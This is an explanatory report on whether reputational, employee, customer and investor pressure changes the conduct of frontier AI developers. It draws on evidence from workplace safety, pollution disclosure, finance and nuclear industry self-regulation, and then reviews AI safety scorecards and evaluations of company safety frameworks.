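# Reputational, investor and employee pressure as informal sanctions on frontier AI developers

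## What are informal sanctions, and how are they supposed to work?

An informal sanction is a penalty that people without legal authority over a company impose on it. For example, staff resign, customers cancel, investors sell their shares, or critics damage the company's reputation. Formal sanctions, such as fines, come from courts and regulators. Lawyers and economists have long debated how far informal sanctions can substitute for legal ones, and Iacobucci (2014) reviews a large literature on the question in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*.

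Informal sanctions have become a practical question for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) are among the best known. Many experts have warned that such models could contribute to catastrophes, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. California responded with SB 53, a law that a State Assembly committee analysis describes as very light-touch, using transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. Such a law depends heavily on people reading what the companies publish and acting on it.

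### What developers publish

Safety disclosure means published information about a developer's risks, tests, incidents or safeguards, whether the company volunteers it or a law requires it. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four duties for developers the law covers. They must publish a safety framework on their website, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. The risk assessments and incident reports go to the state, so customers and investors cannot react to them unless someone makes them public. The law also extends whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which matters because staff often know things the public does not.

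A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting model development. One threshold in the Anthropic version that METR examined was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it would need stronger security and stronger safeguards against misuse.

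A framework gives outsiders something to hold a company to only if its terms are definite, and often they are not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for the developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the field is young, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for actions as serious as pausing development, which left outsiders little basis for judging whether a company had kept its commitments.

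### From publication to changed conduct

Six things have to happen before a disclosure makes a developer behave more safely: information comes out, someone notices and understands it, an audience judges the company, the audience acts on that judgement, this hurts the company, and the company changes what it does. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes much the same sequence for laws that compel disclosure, from calorie counts on menus to pollution reports, and calls it a demanding "action cycle". If each of the six steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed about 26% of the time.

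Informal pressure can fail at the start because the developer holds most of the facts. Outsiders rarely see a test that a company skipped or a result that it left out. The standard they judge by can also change. METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible in a field that changes this fast, but Stelling and colleagues found cases in which companies appeared to have weakened commitments without clear justification. If a company keeps no log of its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision responds to new developments or weakens a commitment.

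Published information then has to reach people who can use it. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed eighteen disclosure policies in the United States and elsewhere and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. Third parties can help by translating technical material into a grade or ranking, though they may have their own agendas. Weil and colleagues also warn that disclosure may be the wrong tool when experts have no agreed measure of a risk or nobody can communicate it clearly, a warning that fits frontier AI well.

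Judging a developer means deciding that a fact reflects badly on that company in particular. Iacobucci's model shows why this is hard when all companies behave alike. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company known to be careful can expect $10 billion in future profit, one known to be careless $6 billion, and one whose character is unknown $8 billion. If only careless companies break a rule, a breach identifies the company as careless and costs it $4 billion. If every company breaks the rule, the audience learns nothing about a company from its breach, and a company that complied would gain at most $2 billion. Several of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read measure risk relative to competitors, which makes it easier for companies to be lax together.

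A harsh judgement still does the company no harm until someone acts on it. Iacobucci distinguishes deliberate punishment from ordinary self-interest. A customer who boycotts a developer to punish it bears the full burden of going without the product but gets only a small share of the benefit, so most people leave the punishing to others. Economists call this a collective-action problem. A customer who leaves because the product might leak private data doesn't face this problem, so Iacobucci thinks self-interested avoidance is the more plausible sanction in markets with many participants. However, it works only when the misconduct affects what the customer gets. A developer that neglects its tests for biological-weapons risk endangers strangers far more than it endangers the subscriber who uses the model to write code. Customers' self-interest does little to prevent such third-party harm,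 meaning harm to people who are not customers, staff or investors of the company that caused it.

The last two steps fail less visibly. Customers seldom explain why they cancel subscriptions, and managers may blame price or a rival's better model. Even managers who understand the real reason may respond by improving whatever outsiders measure. For example, Weil and colleagues note that hospitals required to disclose some aspects of patient safety may let unreported risks grow or discourage high-risk patients from coming. More encouragingly, they also report that some chemical companies required to disclose toxic pollution began to reduce it before the public or the press had reacted.

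### Four audiences, and two ways to respond

The usual terms for what an unhappy audience can do come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A dissatisfied member or customer can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of changing things (voice). Four audiences matter most for frontier developers, and each has its own forms of exit and voice.

| Audience | What it can withhold | Exit | Voice |
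|---|---|---|---|
| Public critics and graders | Approval, credibility | Ending cooperation with the company | Scorecards, press criticism, protest |
| Employees | Labour, expertise | Resigning, or turning down a job offer | Internal objections, open letters, whistleblowing |
| Customers | Revenue | Cancelling or switching to a rival | Complaints, safety terms in contracts |
| Investors | Capital | Selling shares, declining to fund | Shareholder votes, pressure on the board |

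Developers depend little on critics from day to day, so critics influence them mostly through the other three groups. For example, an outside body may publish a scorecard that grades several developers on the same safety criteria. A poor grade begins to hurt a company when a recruit, a corporate buyer or a fund manager takes it seriously. Stelling and colleagues expect public assessment to work this way, particularly where a company's reputation affects its hiring or its dealings with regulators.

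Fombrun, Gardberg and Barnett (2000) use the term "reputational capital" for the part of a company's market value that remains after subtracting what its assets would fetch in liquidation and what its patents and know-how are worth. It grows when managers persuade employees to work hard, customers to buy and investors to hold the stock, and it shrinks when those people withdraw their support.

Exit and voice can interfere with each other. Managers can learn from exit that something is wrong, but not what it is. People who use voice can explain the problem, but this takes effort, and managers can ignore them unless they might plausibly leave. Hirschman had watched Nigeria's state railway lose freight to trucks without improving much. Public money covered the losses, and the customers most likely to complain had already left. A developer with patient backers could be just as indifferent to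 lost subscriptions. And when safety staff resign in protest, the company loses the employees who were most likely to object to its next decision.

### When misconduct pays

The economics of crime has a simple answer to how large a sanction must be to deter, and it applies to informal sanctions too. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 essay, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, measures the deterrent by multiplying the punishment by its probability. A $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction is thus an expected punishment of $100.

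For informal sanctions, let p be the chance that misconduct becomes known and that people attribute it to the company. Let s be the loss that audiences then impose, and g the gain from the misconduct. With probability p the company ends up with g − s, and with probability 1 − p it keeps the whole of g. On average it gets g − p × s. A company that cares only about its average return will therefore behave itself when

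p × s > g.

Suppose a developer could release a model ahead of its rivals by skipping a safety test it had promised to run. It estimates a 0.3 chance of exposure and a resulting loss of $2 billion, so its expected loss is $0.6 billion. If the early release is worth $0.8 billion, skipping the test leaves the company $0.2 billion ahead on average, though it ends up $1.2 billion behind if exposed. To deter it, outsiders would have to raise the chance of exposure above 0.4 or the loss above roughly $2.7 billion. The law adds little deterrence here, since SB 53 caps fines at $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework.

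Legislators can make up for a low chance of detection by setting a heavier fine. Nobody can do this with an informal sanction, because its size, s, is the sum of many separate decisions by people who may be angry, bored or dependent on the product. Each audience can also withhold only what it was already giving. The company partly controls p, the chance that outsiders learn of a failure. Candid disclosure raises p, so a developer that fears sanctions has a reason to disclose less.

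Punishing the wrong company also weakens deterrence. Stigler points out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the difference in expected punishment between offending and not offending. Suppose that a careful developer also runs a 10% risk of the $2 billion loss, perhaps because it published an honest incident report and readers took it as an admission of recklessness. Good behaviour then reduces its expected loss by only (0.3 − 0.1) × $2 billion, or $0.4 billion, so a smaller gain from misbehaving is enough to outweigh the risk.

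Audiences can also punish caution. Investors may sell when a company delays a release, and customers may move to a rival with fewer restrictions. The condition covers this, because the gain from misconduct includes any penalty for caution that the company avoids. Pressure for safety therefore has to outweigh these penalties as well as the ordinary profit from misconduct.

### Cost, words and conduct

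Accounts of successful pressure on companies tend to conflate three effects. The pressure may harm the company, for example by lowering its share price or revenue or by driving researchers away. It may change what the company says, leading to an apology, a new promise or a revised framework. Or it may change what the company does, for example by leading it to run a test it would otherwise have skipped or to hold back a model. A promise to pause training under certain conditions counts as a change in what a developer says, while a training pause, in which the developer temporarily halts some or all training of new models, counts as a change in what it does.

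Any of these can occur without the others. In the example above, the exposed developer lost $2 billion and would still, on the same odds, be right to do the same again. The chemical companies that cleaned up early changed their conduct before any audience had penalized them. Companies appear to improve their practices while changing very little often enough that there is a term for it in environmental policy, greenwashing. Words are also the easiest of the three to observe in AI, which makes them easy to overrate. Stelling and colleagues, who graded documents, caution that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does.

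Showing that informal sanctions changed a company's conduct requires comparing what it did with what it would have done anyway. A developer that delays a model after a public outcry may have been waiting for computing power or a bug fix. Counting only visible scandals and penalties creates the opposite error, underestimating the effect of sanctions, because it leaves out the cases in which deterrence succeeded. If the threat of exposure leads a company to run a safety test it would otherwise have skipped, there is no scandal to record.

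## What happened in other industries when companies were exposed?

Researchers have studied informal sanctions for decades in industries with longer records than AI, including manufacturing, banking and nuclear power. The most convincing study uses an administrative rule that exposed some companies but not others much like them. Comparing the two groups gives a fair idea of what the exposed companies would otherwise have done.

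### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules in the United States but can inspect few workplaces. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million they regulated. In May 2009, the agency told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection exceeded $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. David Michaels, the head of OSHA, called this "regulation by shaming" in a 2010 speech.

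The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. In April 2009, in a region that already used a cutoff, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275. The local paper reported the fine the same day, including details such as missing guardrails and flexible cords in place of fixed wiring.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) measured how such coverage affected other employers. A plant fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but it is much more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA had told only its own staff about the cutoff, so managers could not aim to stay just below it, and fines did not cluster there. For facilities fined close to the cutoff, Johnson counted the violations that inspectors found over the next three years at other facilities in the same sector within 5 km.

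Regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points. Across the 9,761 inspections in the final data, Johnson found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near facilities fined just over the cutoff than near those fined just under it. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations, which is a 73% fall from the average of 2.3 without one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Within 50 km, the fall was smaller, at 0.66 violations, or about 30%.

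The employers seem to have changed their practices as well as their records. Violations in OSHA's most hazardous category fell, and so did repeated and wilful ones. A 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* also reports that, among neighbours of facilities just over the cutoff, inspections following a death or the hospitalization of at least three workers fell by 47% relative to the comparison group. In the same draft, Johnson checked the result by pretending that the cutoff lay at some other amount, and the effect vanished.

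Johnson's best-known estimate is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The number depends heavily on the area counted. The 2017 draft counted only neighbours within 5 km and estimated at least 40. The later estimate uses a 50 km radius, and Johnson told Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) that about 311 inspections of similar facilities within that radius follow a press release.

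Johnson argues that employers responded because of pressure from their workers. A press release about one facility reduced violations at others within 10 km by about 1.8 per inspection in counties where unions were relatively common, but by almost nothing where they were rare. Similarly, violations did not fall in states with right-to-work laws, which let employees decline to pay union dues, but fell by about 1.7 in other states. Workers who learn that a job is dangerous can quit or demand higher pay, and a union makes the demand harder to refuse. However, states with weak unions differ in other ways, and Johnson acknowledges that right-to-work laws may go together with other policies that favour employers.

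A rival explanation is that managers feared OSHA more than they feared bad publicity. News of a large fine nearby may have reminded them of the risk of inspection. Johnson reasoned that managers who were studying OSHA's priorities would fix the hazards named in the coverage. In the final data, named and unnamed hazards each fell by 0.22 violations per inspection. These equal drops count against the rival explanation, but less than they seem to, because the named hazards were less common to begin with and so fell by a larger proportion (25% against 15%), and because a general fear of inspectors would reduce both. The difference between strong-union and weak-union areas is better evidence for Johnson's view, although unions can also help workers complain to OSHA.

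The effect on the publicized facilities is harder to establish. They had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections than facilities fined just under the cutoff, from an average of about 2.5, but the estimate uses only 468 inspections. When Johnson left out inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference shrank to 0.6 and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that shaming works therefore comes mostly from companies that read about someone else. Their expected loss from misconduct rose because they learned that they could be exposed too.

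### Publishing pollution figures

The Toxics Release Inventory was broader, covering careful and careless companies alike. Since 1987, a US law has required manufacturing plants that release more than a threshold amount of listed toxic chemicals to report the quantities, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes them. Nobody had kept such a record before, and the first figures came out in June 1989.

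*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined whether journalists and investors learned anything new from the figures. For investors, it used an event study, which compares a share's actual return around a piece of news with the return predicted from market movements. Companies in the inventory had lower returns than predicted when the EPA released the data, so investors had learned something they disliked. They didn't necessarily disapprove of pollution, because a shareholder with no interest in the environment would still sell on learning that a company faced larger clean-up bills, lawsuits or stricter rules than expected.

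Reported releases then fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. The EPA gave much of the credit to publication and to the citizens' groups and reporters who used the data. This is plausible but hard to check from the inventory. Without earlier records, nobody can tell whether releases were already falling before 1987. Plants also supplied their own figures, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which gave many of them a separate reason to cut emissions. Bui noted in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that the common belief that disclosure caused the fall rested mainly on event studies. Those studies measure how much shareholders lost because of disclosure, so they don't show whether the companies reduced their releases.

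Publishing a plant's emissions also did not guarantee that people nearby would hear about them. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants in the inventory from 1998 to 2009 and found that having more newspapers nearby increased press coverage of a plant's toxic emissions, even though the figures were equally public everywhere. Similarly, Johnson found that OSHA's workplace safety releases had a larger effect in places served by smaller newspapers, which were more likely to cover them.

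### Whose harm do markets punish?

Several researchers have tried to separate the damage to a company's reputation from the cost of its legal penalties. They estimate how much market value a company loses when its misconduct becomes public, then subtract the fines, compensation and clean-up costs:

reputational loss = fall in market value − legal costs.

The remainder represents the worse terms on which investors expect customers, suppliers and lenders to deal with the company from then on.

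*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared share-price losses with legal costs for companies that broke US environmental law. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with penalty data for 148 of them. Share values fell by 1.69% on average at the first report of an allegation. Where the penalties were known, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value, more than the average share-price loss of 0.62%, so there was no loss left to attribute to reputation. Among cases that came to light before settlement, about a fifth of the share-price loss remained after legal costs, but this was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Share-price losses rose with the size of the eventual fine or damage award, and the type of environmental harm made no detectable difference.

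*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the original analysis and got the same result, then applied it to more recent violations. Share prices fell by less after these violations, and the reputational part of the fall was again insignificant on average. Wehrly had also worked on the original study, so this was not a fully independent check.

Fraud against investors, by contrast, has led to large reputational losses. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that when US companies misstated their accounts, the loss from damaged reputation was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. This is probably because the companies had deceived the people they needed to do business with.

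*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) tested that explanation in Britain, where the rules of the time made measurement unusually easy. In the United States, news of misconduct often emerges over several years through rumours, an investigation, charges, a fine and private lawsuits. The British financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange generally said nothing until a case was over, then announced the offence and the penalty together. Private lawsuits seldom followed. The study started with all 341 enforcement announcements from January 2001 to January 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. It excluded cases in which news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unknown or something else might have moved the share price, which left 40.

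In 26 of the 40 cases, the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable financial products. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties, for example through weak controls against money laundering or trades that distorted the market in another company's shares. The figures below are averages, as percentages of the company's market value.

| | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed | All cases |
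|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Change in share price over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 | −1.68 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Change left after fine and compensation | −2.31 | +0.43 | −1.41 |

The regulators fined companies slightly more for harming third parties, yet investors did not mark those companies down. Royal Bank of Scotland paid £750,000 in 2002 for breaking money-laundering rules. A few months later, a subsidiary of the insurer Prudential paid the same fine for mis-selling mortgage policies, along with £11 million in compensation. Although the fines were equal, only Prudential's customers had reason to wonder whether it had mis-sold them other products, because the bank's failure put other people at risk.

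Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fines. The paper's conclusion gives the same ratio for fines and compensation combined, but the ratio calculated from its own figures is about five. The size of the penalty did not predict the reputational loss, and neither did whether the offence had obviously raised profits. The second result suggests that investors were reacting to more than the end of a profitable practice.

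The result for third parties rests on only 14 cases, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a loss of 1%. Still, the difference between these cases and those in which companies had harmed customers or investors was statistically significant, and it agrees with the American work on pollution. When Armour and colleagues put back most of the excluded cases, for a total of 80, the average fall for companies that had harmed customers or investors shrank to 1.32%, while third-party cases still showed almost no reaction. Nobody can rerun the test on newer British data, because regulators there now commonly announce investigations before finishing them.

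Large disasters may be an exception to the pattern. Johnson cites research on the 2010 BP oil spill, which killed 11 workers and polluted the Gulf of Mexico. BP's fuel sales and profit margins declined significantly in the following weeks, even though the spill did not affect the petrol it sold to drivers. But the spill dominated the news, and most of the violations in these studies were far less visible. The ordinary pattern is discouraging for third-party harm from AI, such as a biological attack.

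In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties, because the market adds little or no penalty of its own.

### Sharing a bad name

A company's reputation can also suffer from another company's misconduct. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public came to distrust chemical companies in general. The American industry's trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes for its members. Jennifer Nash observes in a chapter published by the National Academies that trade associations have adopted such codes only in industries that the public and government regard as unsafe or untrustworthy.

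A shared reputation gives companies a reason to care about each other's safety and also a reason to leave the expense to others. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 companies would each lose $1 billion in business if any one of them had a major accident. An upgrade that cut one company's yearly chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points would save that company an expected $1 million a year, and the whole industry $50 million. If the upgrade cost $5 million a year, the company would lose money by paying for it alone, but the other 49 would have good reason to insist on it.

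Companies in an industry body may be unable to make each other meet its standards. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three ways they may fail. Companies can benefit from the industry's better public image without joining (free riding). The worst performers may be the keenest to join because they have the most to gain from a respectable label (adverse selection). Members may also relax their efforts once they have the label (moral hazard).

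King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used Responsible Care to test two predictions about such programmes. Supporters expected membership to make environmental improvement a normal part of how companies worked, while critics expected members to take advantage of the label unless the programme could punish them. The evidence favoured the critics, and King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome the pressure to conform even in a powerful industry body, and that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

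The industry did become cleaner over the same years. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. Public pressure may therefore work even when an industry's own programme adds little. A trade association that points to falling pollution among its members may be taking credit for a decline that would have happened without its programme.

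By 2002 the association had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, for the Tuck School of Business, that his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving Responsible Care, according to a federal report. If so, academic criticism changed the programme's rules. The original study could not have shown whether the new rules changed what happened inside chemical plants.

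### The nuclear operators' ranking

In March 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, US nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards across the industry. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes an extraordinary transformation in nuclear safety after the accident and treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation.

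The book's title describes how the operators saw their position. Most people could not tell one nuclear company from another, so an accident at the worst-run plant might turn the public and politicians against all of them. Even a well-run company had to worry about the weakest operator in the country, because improving its own plants further would not protect it from that backlash.

INPO turned this worry into pressure on individuals. Its staff rated plants against common standards. Every year, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, it held a conference for senior executives of nuclear companies. In a closed session, INPO showed the chief executives a ranking from best to worst performance. An executive near the bottom sat among people whose businesses depended on his plant and who knew enough about reactors to recognize an excuse.

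This was an unusual kind of exposure because the public never saw the ranking. An operator could report its mistakes to INPO without fear of reading about them in the newspaper, so it had less reason to hide them. But outsiders had to trust the industry to act on what it learned.

A nuclear executive who ignored his peers risked more than embarrassment, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down an unsafe plant and insurers could charge higher premiums for a poorly rated one. Responsible Care had no comparable backing in the years that King and Lenox studied.

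The comparison between the two programmes is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of that force. The nuclear industry was small and used similar technology, which made a common ranking easier to draw up. Most electricity companies at the time had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers by helping each other. The federal regulator also changed its approach after Three Mile Island, so the safety improvements may owe as much to the government as to the closed meetings. There was no group of American nuclear plants outside INPO to compare with its members.

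### When did exposure change conduct?

Exposure worked best when someone other than the company had established the facts. OSHA's press releases followed inspections, and INPO's ranking followed evaluations by specialists. King lists clear and impartial assessment, often by third parties, among the features of effective self-regulation. Figures that companies compile themselves can still prompt change, as the Toxics Release Inventory may have done, but it is harder to know whether the companies' conduct improved or only their reporting.

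The audience also needed a personal stake and some power over the company. Workers in areas with strong unions had both, as did the nuclear executives, who faced losses if a rival had an accident. People who lived near a polluting factory had an obvious stake, but they were seldom its customers or lenders, and the share-price studies found that investors expected residents' anger to cost the company little beyond the legal penalty.

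Publicity about one company had the most effect on similar companies. Johnson found in his 2017 draft that workplaces in other sectors did not improve, even those within 5 km of the publicized one. Their managers apparently did not take the story as a warning. Detailed coverage of one company's failure is therefore most likely to influence others that do the same work and could plausibly be exposed next.

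King puts coercion first among the conditions for success. In his view, effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. Research on pollution enforcement supports this. Johnson cites a study in which EPA inspections that ended in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect on other companies. His own results suggest that publicity can achieve more than inspections, but OSHA's inspections were rare and its fines low, so there was plenty of room for publicity to improve compliance. Johnson leaves open whether publicity would work as well where companies already expect frequent inspections and heavy fines.

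## Do scorecards and public criticism change what AI companies do?

OSHA's press releases and INPO's rankings both drew on the work of people who had been inside the plants. Outsiders who grade AI companies seldom have that access. They rely mainly on what the companies choose to publish, and they cannot compel anyone to answer their questions. But they have now graded the leading companies often enough to compare what they asked for with what the companies did.

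### How the AI Safety Index is made

The broadest of these scorecards is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published since December 2024. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, and it hopes to counteract commercial incentives by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), graded nine companies on 37 indicators, each covering one practice or outcome, such as paying outsiders who find flaws in a model or publishing a whistleblowing policy.

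The indicators fall into six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders run or check them |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the published policy identifies, measures, treats and governs risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
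| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Technical disclosure, voluntary codes, incident reporting, lobbying |

The institute's staff collect evidence on each company from its own documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. For the 2026 edition, they stopped collecting on June 3. They also send the companies a survey about matters that rarely become public, such as how a company uses a new model internally before release. This edition's survey had 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it, and the other four companies did not.

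Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best. The grades follow the American school scale, in which an A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and so on down to 0 for an F. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores. A domain with four indicators therefore counts as much as one with ten, so existential safety has more influence than its short list of indicators suggests.

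### The grades since 2024

Anthropic came first in July 2026 with a C+. xAI (founded by Elon Musk), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France) failed. The table compares these results with those of the institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
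| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
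| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Five of the six companies in the first edition raised their scores in the first half of 2025, OpenAI by 0.78 points, but the institute also changed the test over those months. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reported 42 indicators in the first edition, and the second had 33. Nobody can tell how much of the gain came from changes at the companies and how much from the change in indicators.

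Later editions are easier to compare, because the institute has mostly added to the list since then. Anthropic's score has hardly changed. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scores rose again in December 2025 and then fell slightly. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C reflects a loss of just 0.03 points, and the 2026 report lists the new score as a C in one place and a C+ in another. Z.ai and DeepSeek each gained at least half a point in December 2025 and lost much of it by July. The December edition came with an explanation of Chinese regulation, which may have led its reviewers to judge the Chinese companies more generously.

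Meta is the only company whose score has risen every time. Eight companies appear in both of the last two editions. All of them except Meta scored lower in July 2026 than in December 2025, and the average for the eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39.

### Checking companies against their promises

Other graders judge companies against their own promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and reporting the models' limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team counted only evidence that the company itself had published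 by the end of 2024, so a company with good practices but no public documentation scored zero.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average for this was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the scores it describes work out at 17%.) Some of those 11 largely do not develop their own models, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, was also misleading, because companies that made no such models automatically got full marks.

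The study cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. The seven that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business practices better.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, rates the content of AI companies' safety promises. Its 2025 evaluation of safety frameworks, by Stelling and colleagues, gave equal weight to identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. Anthropic came first, just ahead of OpenAI (33%), while Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (16%) were well behind. No company scored above 10% for having a process to look for unfamiliar kinds of risk, and the median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

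Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the evaluation, and both lost marks for the changes. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had covered AI that greatly accelerates AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The new version uses only the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is much harder for an outsider to check.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of AI companies' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. On a strict count, the companies' own accounts of the revisions did not identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Several groups were reading and grading the frameworks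 when these revisions took place. Their scrutiny did not stop companies from weakening their commitments, though it may have kept them from weakening them further.

### What did companies change after criticism?

A company that publishes a policy after a bad grade may be responding to the grade, complying with a new law or carrying out an old plan. Companies seldom say that a critic changed their minds. The next best evidence is that a critic requested a specific change and the company then made it, while the graders' definition of that item stayed the same.

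The publication of whistleblowing policies is the closest thing to evidence that scorecards and public criticism change what AI companies do. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI published its policy in 2024 only after the press revealed highly restrictive clauses against disparaging the company. In July 2025 OpenAI was still the only one of seven companies with a full public policy, and the institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to match it. By December the institute credited Anthropic with sharing details of its policy and promising to publish it soon. Anthropic had published it by June 2026.

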